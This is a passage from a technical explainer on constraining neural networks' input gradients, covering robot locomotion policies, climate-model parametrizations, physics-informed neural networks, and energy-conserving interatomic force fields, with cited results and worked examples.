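| Gradient penalty, weight 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
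| Gradient penalty, weight 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

With a weight of 0.002, the penalty removed over nine-tenths of the jitter and reduced the task return by about a tenth. With a weight of 0.01, the robot became sluggish and the return fell by almost half. The penalty also had to cover every input. The policy received past observations as well as the current one, and when Chen and colleagues penalised only the gradient with respect to the current observation, jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16.

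They then ran the policies on four real humanoid robots, which walked on smooth, soft and rough ground and recovered from pushes. They report hardware measurements only for policies with the penalty, so the trials show that these policies work on real robots but not how much the penalty contributed.

*DAMP* (2026) adds the same penalty when training a humanoid. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the slope by rescaling the network's weight matrices.

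*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for the gradient penalty. In simulation, the penalty gave a task return of 30.73, compared with 36.02 for smoothness rewards and 35.00 for the paper's own method. Lower-body joints exceeded an acceleration limit in 2.09% of time steps with the gradient penalty, and in 0.16% with each of the other two methods.

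Their method limits physical quantities directly instead of constraining the gradient. For example, it limits joint acceleration to 20 rad/s² in the arms and 600 rad/s² in the legs and waist. A bound on the policy's slope doesn't directly limit acceleration, because the action can still change quickly when the observations do. A single gradient penalty also treats arms that should stay still the same as legs that have to react to the ground. However, Panchal and colleagues adapted the gradient penalty for their own setup and didn't test it on the real robot. In both comparisons the researchers' own method did well, so differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement.

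He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, give the slope a physical meaning. In their robot, as in many others, the policy chooses target angles for the joints, and a simple motor controller produces a torque proportional to the distance from the target. For a single joint, the total stiffness, or torque per unit of displacement, is

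k = k_p(1 − αJ),

where k_p is the stiffness of the motor controller, J is the slope of the policy's output along the joint's angle, and α converts that output into an angle. If k_p = 100, the joint has a stiffness of 200 when αJ = −1, 100 when αJ = 0 and 50 when αJ = 0.5. Tightening a Lipschitz bound pushes J towards zero and therefore the stiffness towards 100. A softer joint needs a positive slope, so the useful band isn't centred on zero.

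He and Nakamura also found that they could not lower an ordinary Lipschitz bound much below 2.0 without making the robot unstable, as one would expect if too small a slope cannot keep it upright. They therefore penalised the total stiffness instead. In a simulated test with a constant 40 N force on one hand, the hand's stiffness was about 1,000 N/m when the limit was 1,000 N/m, and about 400 N/m when the limit was 200 N/m. Lowering the limit made the hand less stiff, but the soft constraint did not enforce the lower limit.

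On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, a hand disturbed by a falling 2.5 kg weight settled in 1.2 seconds under He and Nakamura's gradient-constrained policy, compared with 2.4 seconds under a policy without the constraint. They constrain only the slopes along joint positions and leave damping, which depends on the slopes along joint speeds, to future work. Damping matters because, as in the trolley example, a spring without friction never settles.

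### Sign constraints and aviation

A developer often knows which way an action should change but not by how much. For example, when a car approaches a wall, neither a higher closing speed nor a shorter distance should ever reduce braking. If the policy π(d, v) sets the braking at distance d and speed v, these rules are ∂π/∂v ≥ 0 and ∂π/∂d ≤ 0. For the trolley, the signs of the two slopes alone determine whether it is stable.

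A sign constraint lets a few tests cover many situations. If the policy obeys both rules everywhere and brakes at 5 m/s² when the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it must brake at least that hard at every shorter distance and higher speed. Without the rules, the same test would not show how hard the policy brakes at 11 m/s. The constraint alone does not make a car safe, because a policy that never brakes also satisfies both rules.

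Aviation documents discuss related requirements, but mostly for networks that estimate a quantity rather than steer an aircraft. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they demonstrated these methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance. The checks included stability, robustness and intended behaviour. A natural sign constraint for such a network would be that its estimate never rises when a measure of damage rises.

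"Stability" means something different in robustness verification than in control. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) defines a network as locally stable if its output stays between two limits when its input changes slightly, for example by 5%. This is closer to a Lipschitz bound than to the eigenvalue condition on a feedback loop. For example, the policy π(x) = 0 is stable in Ducoffe's sense even if the machine it controls is unstable.

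Ducoffe also lists "partial input monotony", a sign constraint on some of the inputs, as a required property of surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slower calculation. One such model appears in the talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. An obvious rule for it is that the estimated braking distance never falls as the landing speed rises. This rule is a hypersafety property, meaning one that compares two or more runs of a program, because it compares the estimates at two speeds.

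None of this is a general requirement that learned controllers in aircraft satisfy a gradient constraint. The report with Collins Aerospace recommends no specific method, and EASA says the tools need further development before they can handle large networks. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that more research is needed to find workable ways to show compliance with the agency's guidance.

### Climate simulations that crashed

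Feedback can also occur without a controller, as it does in global climate models. These models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to represent individual storm clouds, so they need an estimate of how much the clouds heat and moisten the air. A neural network can learn this from detailed simulations. Its inputs are the temperature and humidity at each height in a column. Its outputs change those values, which become its inputs at the next step. In several cases, networks that predicted the training data well made the whole simulation crash.

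In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) used the network's Jacobian to find out why. They combined it with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which air rises and sinks under its own buoyancy. They then computed the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix at different wavelengths, much as one does for A + BK. The real part of each eigenvalue gives the wave's growth rate, and the imaginary part gives its speed.

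For a network that had crashed a simulation after six days, the calculation found many growing waves that travelled at 10 to 25 m/s. Brenowitz and colleagues then set the Jacobian's upper-atmosphere entries to zero. Fast, growing waves remained when they did this for only humidity or only temperature. When they did it for both, the remaining unstable waves stood still or moved at no more than about 1 m/s. A network trained without upper-atmosphere humidity and temperature as inputs had already run stably in the full simulation.

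The first network probably failed because its output depended on humidity in the upper atmosphere as if that humidity caused rain. Storms carry water upwards, so high humidity there accompanies rain in the data, but it's mostly a result of the storm. A car classifier that relies on the colour red makes a similar mistake. The mistake does no harm when the network predicts recorded data, but it creates a false feedback in a simulation, where the network's errors change its later inputs.

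The calculation gave a less clear result for two networks trained on a different climate model. One had run stably for several simulated years, while the other always crashed within about two weeks. Their Jacobians were so noisy that even the stable network appeared to produce growing waves that travelled faster than 300 m/s. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobian over many randomly altered copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does for saliency maps. With alterations of about 1%, the crashing network had many waves growing at around 1 per day, while the stable one had only a few, which grew slowly.

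They had chosen the atmospheric state for this analysis by tracing a crash back to its origin, so the analysis explained a crash that had already happened. But the calculation also predicted that averaging the network's outputs over altered inputs would remove most of the growing waves once the alterations reached about 16%. In the full climate model, every simulation with alterations of 15% or less crashed within 21 days, while those with 20% ran longer. Brenowitz and colleagues do not recommend this averaging as a general solution, because large alterations push the inputs outside the training data.

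The waves explain how a simulation begins to drift, but probably not the final crash. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the drift takes the simulation to states unlike any in the training data, where the network's predictions become extreme. The Jacobian at the starting state contains no information about that stage.

### Far from the operating point

The same limitation applies to every argument from a local slope. In the example dx/dt = x + u, suppose the policy is −2x near the target but never exceeds 1 in size:

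π(x) = −2x for |x| ≤ 0.5, and otherwise −1 for positive x and 1 for negative x.

Two ReLU units can compute this policy. Its slope at zero is −2, well inside the safe band, and its Lipschitz constant is only 2. The state returns to the target if it starts at x = 0.9. If it starts at x = 1.2, even the policy's strongest response gives dx/dt = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the state moves further away and never returns.

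The slope at a single point can also exaggerate a problem, because the effect of a wrong slope depends on how wide a range of states it covers. For example, adding the ripple 0.01·sin(10,000x) to the policy −2x makes the slope at zero 98, so the target is unstable. But the ripple never changes the action by more than 0.01, and the state always returns to within 0.01 of the target.

Both problems disappear if the slope condition holds everywhere. If π(0) = 0 and the slope lies between −20 and −2 at every x, then π(x) equals x times a number in that range, because the average slope between 0 and x must also lie in it. With an update every 0.1 s, each step multiplies x by a factor between −0.9 and 0.9, so any deviation, however large, shrinks by at least a tenth. This guarantee requires a hard constraint over the whole range of states and an actuator strong enough to carry out the network's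 commands.

With several state variables, checking the eigenvalues at each state separately is generally not enough, because the directions in which deviations grow and shrink can change as the machine moves. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, set lower and upper limits on each entry of the policy's Jacobian that hold for every input. They then solve an optimisation problem whose solution, if one exists, proves that disturbances with limited total energy cause a response with limited total energy. The proof covers every policy within the limits, so training can continue without a new proof as long as the policy stays within them.

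Jin and Lavaei tested this approach on simulated aircraft flying in formation and on frequency control in a power grid. They scaled down the network's weights whenever the policy's Lipschitz constant exceeded the certified limit. Their theorem requires the linear part of the machine to be stable without the policy, which rules out dx/dt = x + u. An engineer would first have to add a fixed controller, such as −2x, and let the network adjust that controller's output.

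## How does a physical equation become a condition on gradients?

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. If a network represents that quantity, its input gradient contains those rates, so the law becomes a constraint on the network. Physicists therefore often have a gradient condition from the start, whereas control engineers derive a condition on a policy's slope from how the machine moves.

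### A network as the unknown solution

Consider a thin metal rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature zero. The temperature u(x, t) at position x and time t obeys the heat equation

∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²,

where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. The second derivative on the right is the curvature of the temperature profile. At the top of a hot spot the profile curves downwards, so the temperature there falls. If κ = 1 and the rod starts with the profile sin(πx), the exact solution is sin(πx)·exp(−π²t), a hot spot that keeps its shape as it fades.

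A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, finds such a solution by training. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis published the method in 2019. The network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û(x, t) of the temperature. Automatic differentiation gives ∂û/∂t, which is one entry of the input gradient, and a second pass gives ∂²û/∂x². The residual is the amount by which the estimate fails to satisfy the equation:

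r(x, t) = ∂û/∂t − κ ∂²û/∂x².

Training then minimises the sum of three averages:

- r² over sampled positions and times, known as collocation points;
- (û(x, 0) − sin(πx))² over sampled positions at the start;
- û² over sampled times at the two ends.

Nobody has to measure the temperature at the collocation points, because the correct residual is always zero. The other two averages select the solution for this particular rod. To adjust the weights, the software also differentiates the residual, including the input derivatives in it, with respect to each weight.

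For example, the estimate sin(πx)·exp(−9t) has the right starting profile and the right temperature at both ends. But at the middle of the rod at time zero, ∂û/∂t is −9 and ∂²û/∂x² is −9.87, so the residual is 0.87. Reducing the residual makes the estimated temperature fall faster, as the equation requires.

This is a soft constraint, applied at a finite set of points. *Constraint-Guided PINNs* (Rombouts, Van Baelen and Karsmakers, 2025) solves the rod problem with 1,024 collocation points, 128 points at the starting time, and 128 at the rod's ends.

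### Why plain ReLU networks fail

Because a ReLU network is linear within each activation region, its second derivatives are zero at almost every collocation point. The computed residual of the heat equation therefore reduces to ∂û/∂t, which is zero if the network's output stays at the starting temperature for all t. With enough units to follow sin(πx) closely, such a network brings all three averages almost to zero, although the temperature at the middle of the real rod falls from 1 to 0.37 by t = 0.1.

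Developers therefore use smooth units for second-order equations. Rombouts and colleagues chose tanh for this reason. Equations with only first derivatives are less of a problem, because a ReLU network can approximate a changing slope with many short straight pieces.

### What a small residual is worth

Take the equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1, where u′ is the rate of change over time. Suppose the network has the correct starting value and its residual never exceeds ε in size. The error e = û − u then obeys e′ = −e + r. Any error that the residual introduces at time s has shrunk by the factor exp(−(t − s)) at time t, so

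|e(t)| ≤ ∫₀ᵗ ε·exp(−(t − s)) ds = ε(1 − exp(−t)).

For u′ = u, errors grow by the factor exp(t − s) instead, and the limit becomes ε(exp(t) − 1). With ε = 0.001, the two equations give very different results at t = 10:

| Equation | Limit on the error | Largest error at t = 10 | True value at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u′ = −u | ε(1 − exp(−t)) | 0.001 | 0.000045 |
| u′ = u | ε(exp(t) − 1) | 22 | 22,026 |

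If u is a machine's distance from its target in metres, the same small residual keeps the estimate within a millimetre under one equation but allows an error of 22 metres under the other. However, the 22-metre error is smaller relative to the true value. An error of 22 in 22,026 is only 0.1%, while an error of 0.001 is about 22 times the true value of 0.000045. Relative error matters if, for example, u is a small probability of failure. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of error is harmful before choosing a target for the residual.

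For a general equation u′ = F(u), the slope of F plays the same role as the slope of the feedback loop in control. If the slope of F never exceeds a positive number L and the residual stays within ε, the error at time t is at most ε(exp(Lt) − 1)/L. In an undamped oscillation, errors neither die out nor grow exponentially, but they can accumulate, so the energy may drift even when the residual is small.

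These limits require the residual to be small at every moment, but training reduces its average over samples. A residual of 1 that lasts for 0.01 time units at the start shifts u by about 0.01. Under u′ = u, that shift grows to about 220 by t = 10. Only about one of 1,000 random times between 0 and 10 would fall in that interval, so a limit on the residual at every moment needs a proof.

### Why training can fail

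Suppose û equals the correct temperature plus the ripple 0.01·sin(10πx). The temperature is wrong by at most 0.01, but the second derivative of the ripple reaches 9.87. The squared residual is therefore about a million times the squared temperature error. Training will mostly reduce the residual and may fit the starting profile poorly.

No fixed weight on the residual can solve this for every problem, because the right weight depends on the physical quantities. Rombouts and colleagues studied four rods with lengths of 1 or 5 and values of κ from 0.04 to 25. The temperature at the middle of the rod initially changes at a rate of about −0.016 in the slowest rod and −247 in the fastest.

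If the residual dominates the loss, training can also settle close to the useless solution û = 0. This estimate satisfies the heat equation and has the correct temperature at both ends, so only its error in the starting profile adds to the loss.

Researchers documented such failures in 2021, early in the method's history. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris described the imbalance between loss terms and proposed adjusting their weights during training. Krishnapriyan and co-authors reported that the residual penalty could make training fail even on simple equations, such as convection, in which a pattern moves at constant speed without changing shape. Their networks were large enough to represent the solutions, so the researchers traced the failures to a loss that was hard to minimise.

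In a newer method, Rombouts and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a tolerance on the residual. When the residual exceeds the tolerance, each update pushes 1.5 times as hard towards satisfying the equation as towards fitting the data. The tolerance tightens whenever the network meets 95% of the constraints. To exclude û = 0, they also insert the starting profile into the heat equation, which gives the required rate of change at time zero. For a rod of length 1 with κ = 1, this rate is −9.87 at the middle, while û = 0 has a rate of zero. They report more stable training without a computationally demanding search for weights, but they tested only heat flow in a rod, and the constraint remains soft.

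*NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026) combines the network with a conventional numerical solver. The network proposes a state of the system, the solver advances it in time, and training reduces the difference between the solver's result and the network's prediction. The physics enters through the solver instead of through a penalty on the network's derivatives. Chandran and colleagues say this makes training less sensitive to the weighting of the loss and improves results on stiff equations, in which some quantities change much faster than others.

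Developers have more remedies than in 2021, but the evidence for these two comes from their inventors' own test problems. The review *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026) still warns that training a PINN may not reach the best solution.

### Comparison with numerical solvers

Conventional solvers need no training. The finite-difference method stores the temperature on a grid, replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring values, and moves forward in small time steps. According to *Beyond Data-Driven*, conventional solvers for linear equations on simple shapes reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic with much less computation than PINNs.

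*Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) compares the running times of a PINN and a finite-difference solver for waves in an elastic solid. The solver took 20.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to compute 100 time steps. On the same kind of hardware, a trained PINN took 219 seconds to compute all 100, but only 1.91 seconds to compute the last one, because it can skip the earlier ones. Training had taken between 4.5 and almost 11 hours on a graphics processor. Using the PINN to compute a single time step saves about 18.6 seconds, so it would take almost 900 such evaluations to make up for even the shortest training time, and only if each one would otherwise need a new run of the solver.

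A network is more useful when one training run covers many problems. In *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026), the network calculates how layered solids deform under a load and takes the problem's parameters as additional inputs. Once trained, it needs only one forward pass for each combination of parameters, whereas a finite-element solver, which divides the object into small blocks, has to solve a new set of equations each time. PINNs can also estimate an unknown coefficient such as κ from measurements by adjusting it together with the weights. For a single problem with a known equation, a conventional solver is usually better.

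### When no equation is known

Engineers often have measurements but no equation. They may still have a belief about the slopes, for example that an engine's fuel consumption changes smoothly with its speed. Aglietti, Della Santa and colleagues (2024), in *GradINN*, express such a belief with a second network. One network, U, predicts the quantity. The other, G, has one output for each input and represents the expected gradient of U. Training minimises

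average of (U(x) − y)² over the measurements + average of ‖∇U(x) − G(x)‖² over extra points,

where y is the measured value. The extra points need no measurements.

Training adjusts both networks. G's outputs are almost constant at first, so G initially pulls U towards a constant slope. If the measurements require the slope to vary, G can gradually learn to match it. Training tends to favour a smoother U, because G would have to learn a complicated gradient if U swung wildly between measurements. But the gradient penalty can reach zero for any gradient that G can copy, so the data can override this tendency, and the penalty doesn't guarantee anything about the final slopes.

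Aglietti and colleagues tested the method on a standard function of five variables,

10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

The paper compares GradINN with an ordinary network, weight decay, and Sobolev training, which fits the true slopes as well as the values at the training examples. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error when GradINN uses 1,000 extra points.

| Training examples | Ordinary | Weight decay | Sobolev training | GradINN |
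|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.24 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

GradINN improved the slopes too. The true slope along x₅ is 5 everywhere. With 200 examples, the ordinary network's typical error in this slope was 1.74, compared with 0.05 for GradINN. Surprisingly, GradINN also did better than Sobolev training, which had access to the true slopes, possibly because Sobolev training used slopes only at the training examples, while GradINN also constrained the network between them. With 500 examples, the measurements were sufficient and GradINN no longer improved the predictions.

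A wrong belief about the gradient can harm the fit when data are scarce. In the journal version, *Gradient-informed neural networks* (2026), Aglietti and colleagues fitted a curve with about ten oscillations from 30 measurements. U lost the oscillations when G started out smooth, but recovered them when G's initial outputs varied rapidly. They also suggest giving G only positive outputs if the quantity should always rise, which would softly constrain the sign of U's gradient.

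The journal version also reports lower errors than an ordinary network on five engineering data sets and on a 107-input problem about water flow through fractured rock. But an ordinary network is a weak baseline when data are scarce, since weight decay alone removed about three-quarters of its error in the earlier test with 200 examples. The results therefore support adding some constraint on smoothness, but give less reason to prefer GradINN to simpler methods.

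### Learning the probability of staying safe

A physical equation can also describe a risk. If random gusts push a machine, there may be no action that is certain to keep it safe, so an engineer may want to know the probability that it stays safe for the next ten seconds. A controller that tries to raise this probability needs the probability's gradient, for the same reason that a safety filter needs the gradient of a barrier function.

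Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, show that such probabilities satisfy differential equations. In their simplest example, a state x drifts upwards at rate 1 while random noise disturbs it, and the safe set is x ≥ 2. Let F(x, T) be the probability that a machine starting below 2 reaches the safe set within time T. After a very short time h, the state has moved by h on average, with variance h. F(x, T + h) is the average of F(·, T) over the possible new states, which is approximately

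F + h ∂F/∂x + (h/2) ∂²F/∂x².

Subtracting F and dividing by h gives

∂F/∂T = ∂F/∂x + ½ ∂²F/∂x².

The noise produces the second derivative, so this equation also requires a smooth network.

The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the system many times and counts successes, but the gradients it gives are noisy. With 1,000 runs and a true probability of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Subtracting independent estimates at two states 0.1 apart and dividing by 0.1 gives a slope with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the true slope is 0.1, the estimated slope has the wrong sign about a third of the time, and in those cases a controller using it would push the machine the wrong way.

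Wang and colleagues trained a PINN on simulation results and the equation. The simulations started only from states between −10 and −4 and covered times up to 8, but the test included starting states up to 2 and times up to 10. The PINN's average error in the probability was 0.003, compared with 0.015 for a network trained without the equation and 0.092 for the best of several standard curve-fitting methods. Its average error in the slope was 0.0006, compared with 0.0278 for slopes calculated from differences between Monte Carlo estimates. In another test, the PINN took the drift rate as an additional input, and its average error was 0.007 at drift rates absent from the training data.

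They also prove that if the error in F is at most δ₁ on the boundary of the region and the residual is at most δ₂, then the error inside is at most δ₁ + 2Cδ₂/σ². Here σ is the strength of the noise, and C grows exponentially with the width of the region. In the example, σ = 1 and the region is 12 wide, so the formula in their proof gives C ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵. The second term would then stay below 0.01 only if the residual stayed below about 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic could not achieve.

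This limit is much larger than it needs to be. Because F is an average over random paths, a residual of at most δ₂ adds at most δ₂ to the error per unit of time, or Tδ₂ in total. For T = 10 and a residual of 0.001, that is 0.01. Neither limit covers the gradient, and both are useful only if δ₁ is small, which is impossible here. At T = 0, the true probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe set, so any continuous network must be wrong by at least 0.5 close to the edge. Wang and colleagues found larger errors there, but consider them unimportant because a controller uses probabilities for larger T.

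Wang and colleagues also estimated the safety probability of a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, which has four state variables, and used a learned probability to control a simulated machine with one state variable. They measured the gradient errors in the example with one variable and a known solution, so these errors are weak evidence about the gradients for a more complex machine.

A learned probability that is slightly too high may lead a controller to accept an unsafe action. As a partial remedy, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes simulating the controlled system from many starting states and calculating an upper limit on the rate of safety violations that holds with high confidence. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead trains a network to prove that the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state is at least a chosen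 threshold. If the success rate must be at least 99%, a proven minimum of 99.2% is more useful than an estimate of 99.5% that could be wrong by one percentage point.

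## Why compute forces as the gradient of an energy?

A penalty on a residual makes violations of a physical law smaller but does not rule them out. To enforce conservation of energy, a developer can instead have the network predict an energy and compute the forces as its negative gradient, which makes the forces conservative whatever weights the network has. Most neural networks that simulate atoms work this way, but several recent ones predict the forces directly because this is faster. The two kinds of network can predict almost the same forces, so comparing them shows what the gradient constraint itself contributes.

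### From positions to forces

An interatomic potential is a function V that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns their potential energy. The force on atom j is

fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ,

where rⱼ contains the atom's three coordinates. For N atoms, the forces are therefore the input gradient of V along all 3N coordinates, with the sign reversed. They push the atoms towards lower energy.

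Chemists can calculate V with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Developers therefore train a network on the results of these calculations and use the network instead. Most current designs pass information between atoms within a few ångströms of each other (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), then predict an energy for each atom and add these energies to get V.

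The main use of these forces is molecular dynamics. Software computes the forces, moves the atoms over a time step of about 1 femtosecond, then repeats, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Each output changes the next input, as with a policy that steers a machine, so small errors can build up. Another use is geometry optimisation, which looks for a stable structure by moving the atoms along the forces until the forces almost vanish.

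### Conservative forces and symmetric Jacobians

A force field F is conservative if it is the negative gradient of some energy V. The work it does between two positions then equals the drop in V, so it does no net work around a closed path. Its Jacobian has the entries

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = −∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

For a smooth V, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the Jacobian is symmetric.

The converse also holds. Suppose the Jacobian of F is symmetric everywhere, and define V(x) as minus the work that F does along the straight line from the origin to x:

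V(x) = −∫₀¹ F(tx)·x dt.

Differentiating along xᵢ gives

∂V/∂xᵢ = −∫₀¹ [Fᵢ(tx) + t Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ(tx)] dt.

Because of the symmetry, ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ equals ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The expression in brackets is then the derivative of t·Fᵢ(tx) with respect to t, so the integral equals Fᵢ(x). Therefore F = −∇V, so F is conservative.

This argument applies only in a region without holes. Simulations of liquids and crystals often use a repeating box, where an atom that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. A constant force to the right has a Jacobian of zeros, which is symmetric, but it does work every time the atom crosses the box. The path across the box is closed but cannot shrink to a point, like a path around a hole.

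A network that computes forces by differentiating a smooth energy has conservation as a hard constraint over the whole region. A direct-force model outputs three force components for each atom, and its design doesn't relate them to one another. To be conservative, it has to learn a symmetric Jacobian from data, which for 30 atoms means satisfying 4,005 equalities at every arrangement of the atoms.

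### A 1% error that accumulates

Suppose a particle of mass 1 moves in a plane on a spring that pulls it towards the origin with the force (−x, −y). If it travels round the unit circle at speed 1, its kinetic and potential energy are ½ each, so its total energy is 1. Now suppose a direct-force model adds a small swirl:

F = (−x, −y) + c(−y, x), with c = 0.01.

The swirl is perpendicular to the spring force and 1% as large. The Jacobian of F is not symmetric, because the first component of F has slope −c along y and the second has slope c along x.

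On an anticlockwise turn, the swirl pushes the particle forwards with a force of c around the whole circumference, doing 2πc of work, or about 0.063. The particle starts the next turn with more energy and gains even more. Its energy grows as exp(ct), so it doubles about every 11 turns and increases more than 500-fold in 100 turns.

A particle travelling clockwise loses energy at the same relative rate, but the losses do not generally cancel the gains. For example, swinging along a straight line combines equal clockwise and anticlockwise motions. The clockwise part shrinks while the anticlockwise part keeps growing, so the energy rises by 20% after 10 swings and reaches about 270 times its starting value after 100.

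A conservative error of the same size does far less harm. If the model makes the spring 1% too stiff, the particle conserves a slightly wrong energy. When the particle starts from the same circular motion, its true energy always stays within 0.01% of its starting value. A test that measures only the average size of the force error would give both models the same score.

### Direct and gradient forces in liquid water

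Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined whether such errors matter in realistic simulations, mostly of liquid water. They trained two versions of PET, a graph neural network, on the same data, one that differentiates an energy to get forces and one that predicts forces directly. They did the same with SOAP-BPNN, an older and less accurate design. They also tested four general-purpose models that other groups had trained on many materials. MACE-MP-0 and SevenNet compute forces as gradients of an energy, while ORB-v2 and EquiformerV2 predict them directly.

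PET's average force error was 19.4 meV/Å when it computed forces as gradients and 24.8 meV/Å when it predicted them directly (1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Both errors are well under 1% of the typical forces within a water molecule, which are about 3,900 meV/Å. Part of the difference arises because a direct model computes the force on an atom from that atom's surroundings, whereas a gradient also includes how moving the atom changes its neighbours' energies, which depend on atoms further away. Another round of information exchange between neighbours, which lets more distant atoms affect the force, reduced direct PET's error by about a quarter but gradient PET's by only about a tenth.

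Bigi and colleagues measured how far each force field was from being conservative with

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is zero if J is symmetric and 1 if J has no symmetric part. They also calculated the work that the forces do while one water molecule turns, changes shape and returns to its original position. The results for the direct-force models were:

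| Model | λ | Work around the closed path |
|---|---|---|
| PET, direct | 0.004 | 132 meV |
| ORB-v2 | 0.015 | 15 meV |
| EquiformerV2 | 0.017 | −241 meV |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct | 0.032 | −410 meV |

The swirl example has a λ of 0.01, within the range of these models. The typical thermal energy at room temperature, for comparison with the last column, is about 26 meV. The gradient models did no net work, apart from rounding errors. The two EquiformerV2 figures come from different sizes of the model. ORB does little work on this path although its λ is larger than PET's, which shows how much the result depends on the path. Bigi and colleagues therefore give more weight to the energy a model gains or loses in a simulation.

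A single λ also doesn't show where the error lies. For pairs of atoms about 6 Å apart, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian was about as large as the Jacobian itself. Forces between distant atoms are weak, so this error hardly affects the overall λ, but it can distort slow movements that involve many molecules.

### Heating and thermostats

An isolated system's total energy should stay constant. With gradient forces, the temperature of the simulated water fluctuated around its starting value. With PET's direct forces, it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond, fast enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in about 10 picoseconds, and ORB heated the water ten times as fast. ORB and EquiformerV2 also heated graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium. Bigi and colleagues conclude that direct forces alone are useless for constant-energy simulations.

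Many simulations instead hold the temperature constant with a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes kinetic energy. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, and a global one rescales all velocities together. The table gives average temperatures for a target of 300 K. A shorter response time means a stronger thermostat.

| Thermostat and response time | PET, gradient | PET, direct | ORB, direct |
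|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 1,000 fs | 300.3 K | 312.8 K | 351.0 K |
| Local, 100 fs | 300.1 K | 301.4 K | 304.2 K |
| Local, 10 fs | 300.1 K | 300.1 K | 300.4 K |
| Global, 10 fs: all atoms | 300.1 K | 300.3 K | 301.0 K |
| Global, 10 fs: hydrogen | 299.6 K | 295.6 K | 336.2 K |
| Global, 10 fs: oxygen | 301.0 K | 309.9 K | 229.5 K |

The strongest local thermostat restores the right temperature, but it constantly disturbs the water molecules and slows their diffusion by a factor of about five. The simulation then has to run about five times as long to sample as many independent arrangements, which takes more computing time than direct forces save. The global thermostat disturbs the motion less and gets the average temperature right, but only because one element is too hot while the other is too cold. A more elaborate thermostat, which had controlled another kind of error in simulated water,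 left the temperature at 524 K with direct PET and about 1,180 K with ORB.

### Geometry optimisation

A swirl does less harm in geometry optimisation. If each step moves the particle on the spring by a tenth of the force, the swirl bends the path slightly, but the distance from the origin still shrinks by about a tenth per step. The particle has no momentum, so it can't build up energy from one turn to the next. The swirl causes problems where the energy is almost flat. Without the spring, it would drive the particle round and round, and the force would never vanish.

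Bigi and colleagues ran the same standard optimiser with each model and counted a run as successful if the forces fell below a strict threshold within 1,000 steps.

| Model | Forces | Single water molecules | Liquid water | Small organic molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | Gradient | 94% | 83% | 94% |
| SevenNet | Gradient | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| ORB-v2 | Direct | 69% | 9% | 1% |
| PET | Gradient | 83% | 58% | not tested |
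| PET | Direct | 75% | 52% | not tested |
| SOAP-BPNN | Gradient | 91% | 59% | not tested |
| SOAP-BPNN | Direct | 79% | 0% | not tested |

ORB's failures may not be due only to how it computes forces, because it also differs from MACE and SevenNet in its architecture and training data. The two versions of PET are a fairer comparison, and their success rates differ by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Direct SOAP-BPNN had nearly three times the force error of its gradient version, so its failure on liquid water may have as much to do with inaccurate forces as with non-conservative ones. A looser threshold might also have let more of the direct models finish.

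### The gradient of a rough energy

Differentiating an energy does not by itself ensure that a simulation conserves it, because the atoms move in finite time steps. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, use a theorem that limits the change in total energy over a simulated time T to

CΔt² + C_N Δtᴺ T,

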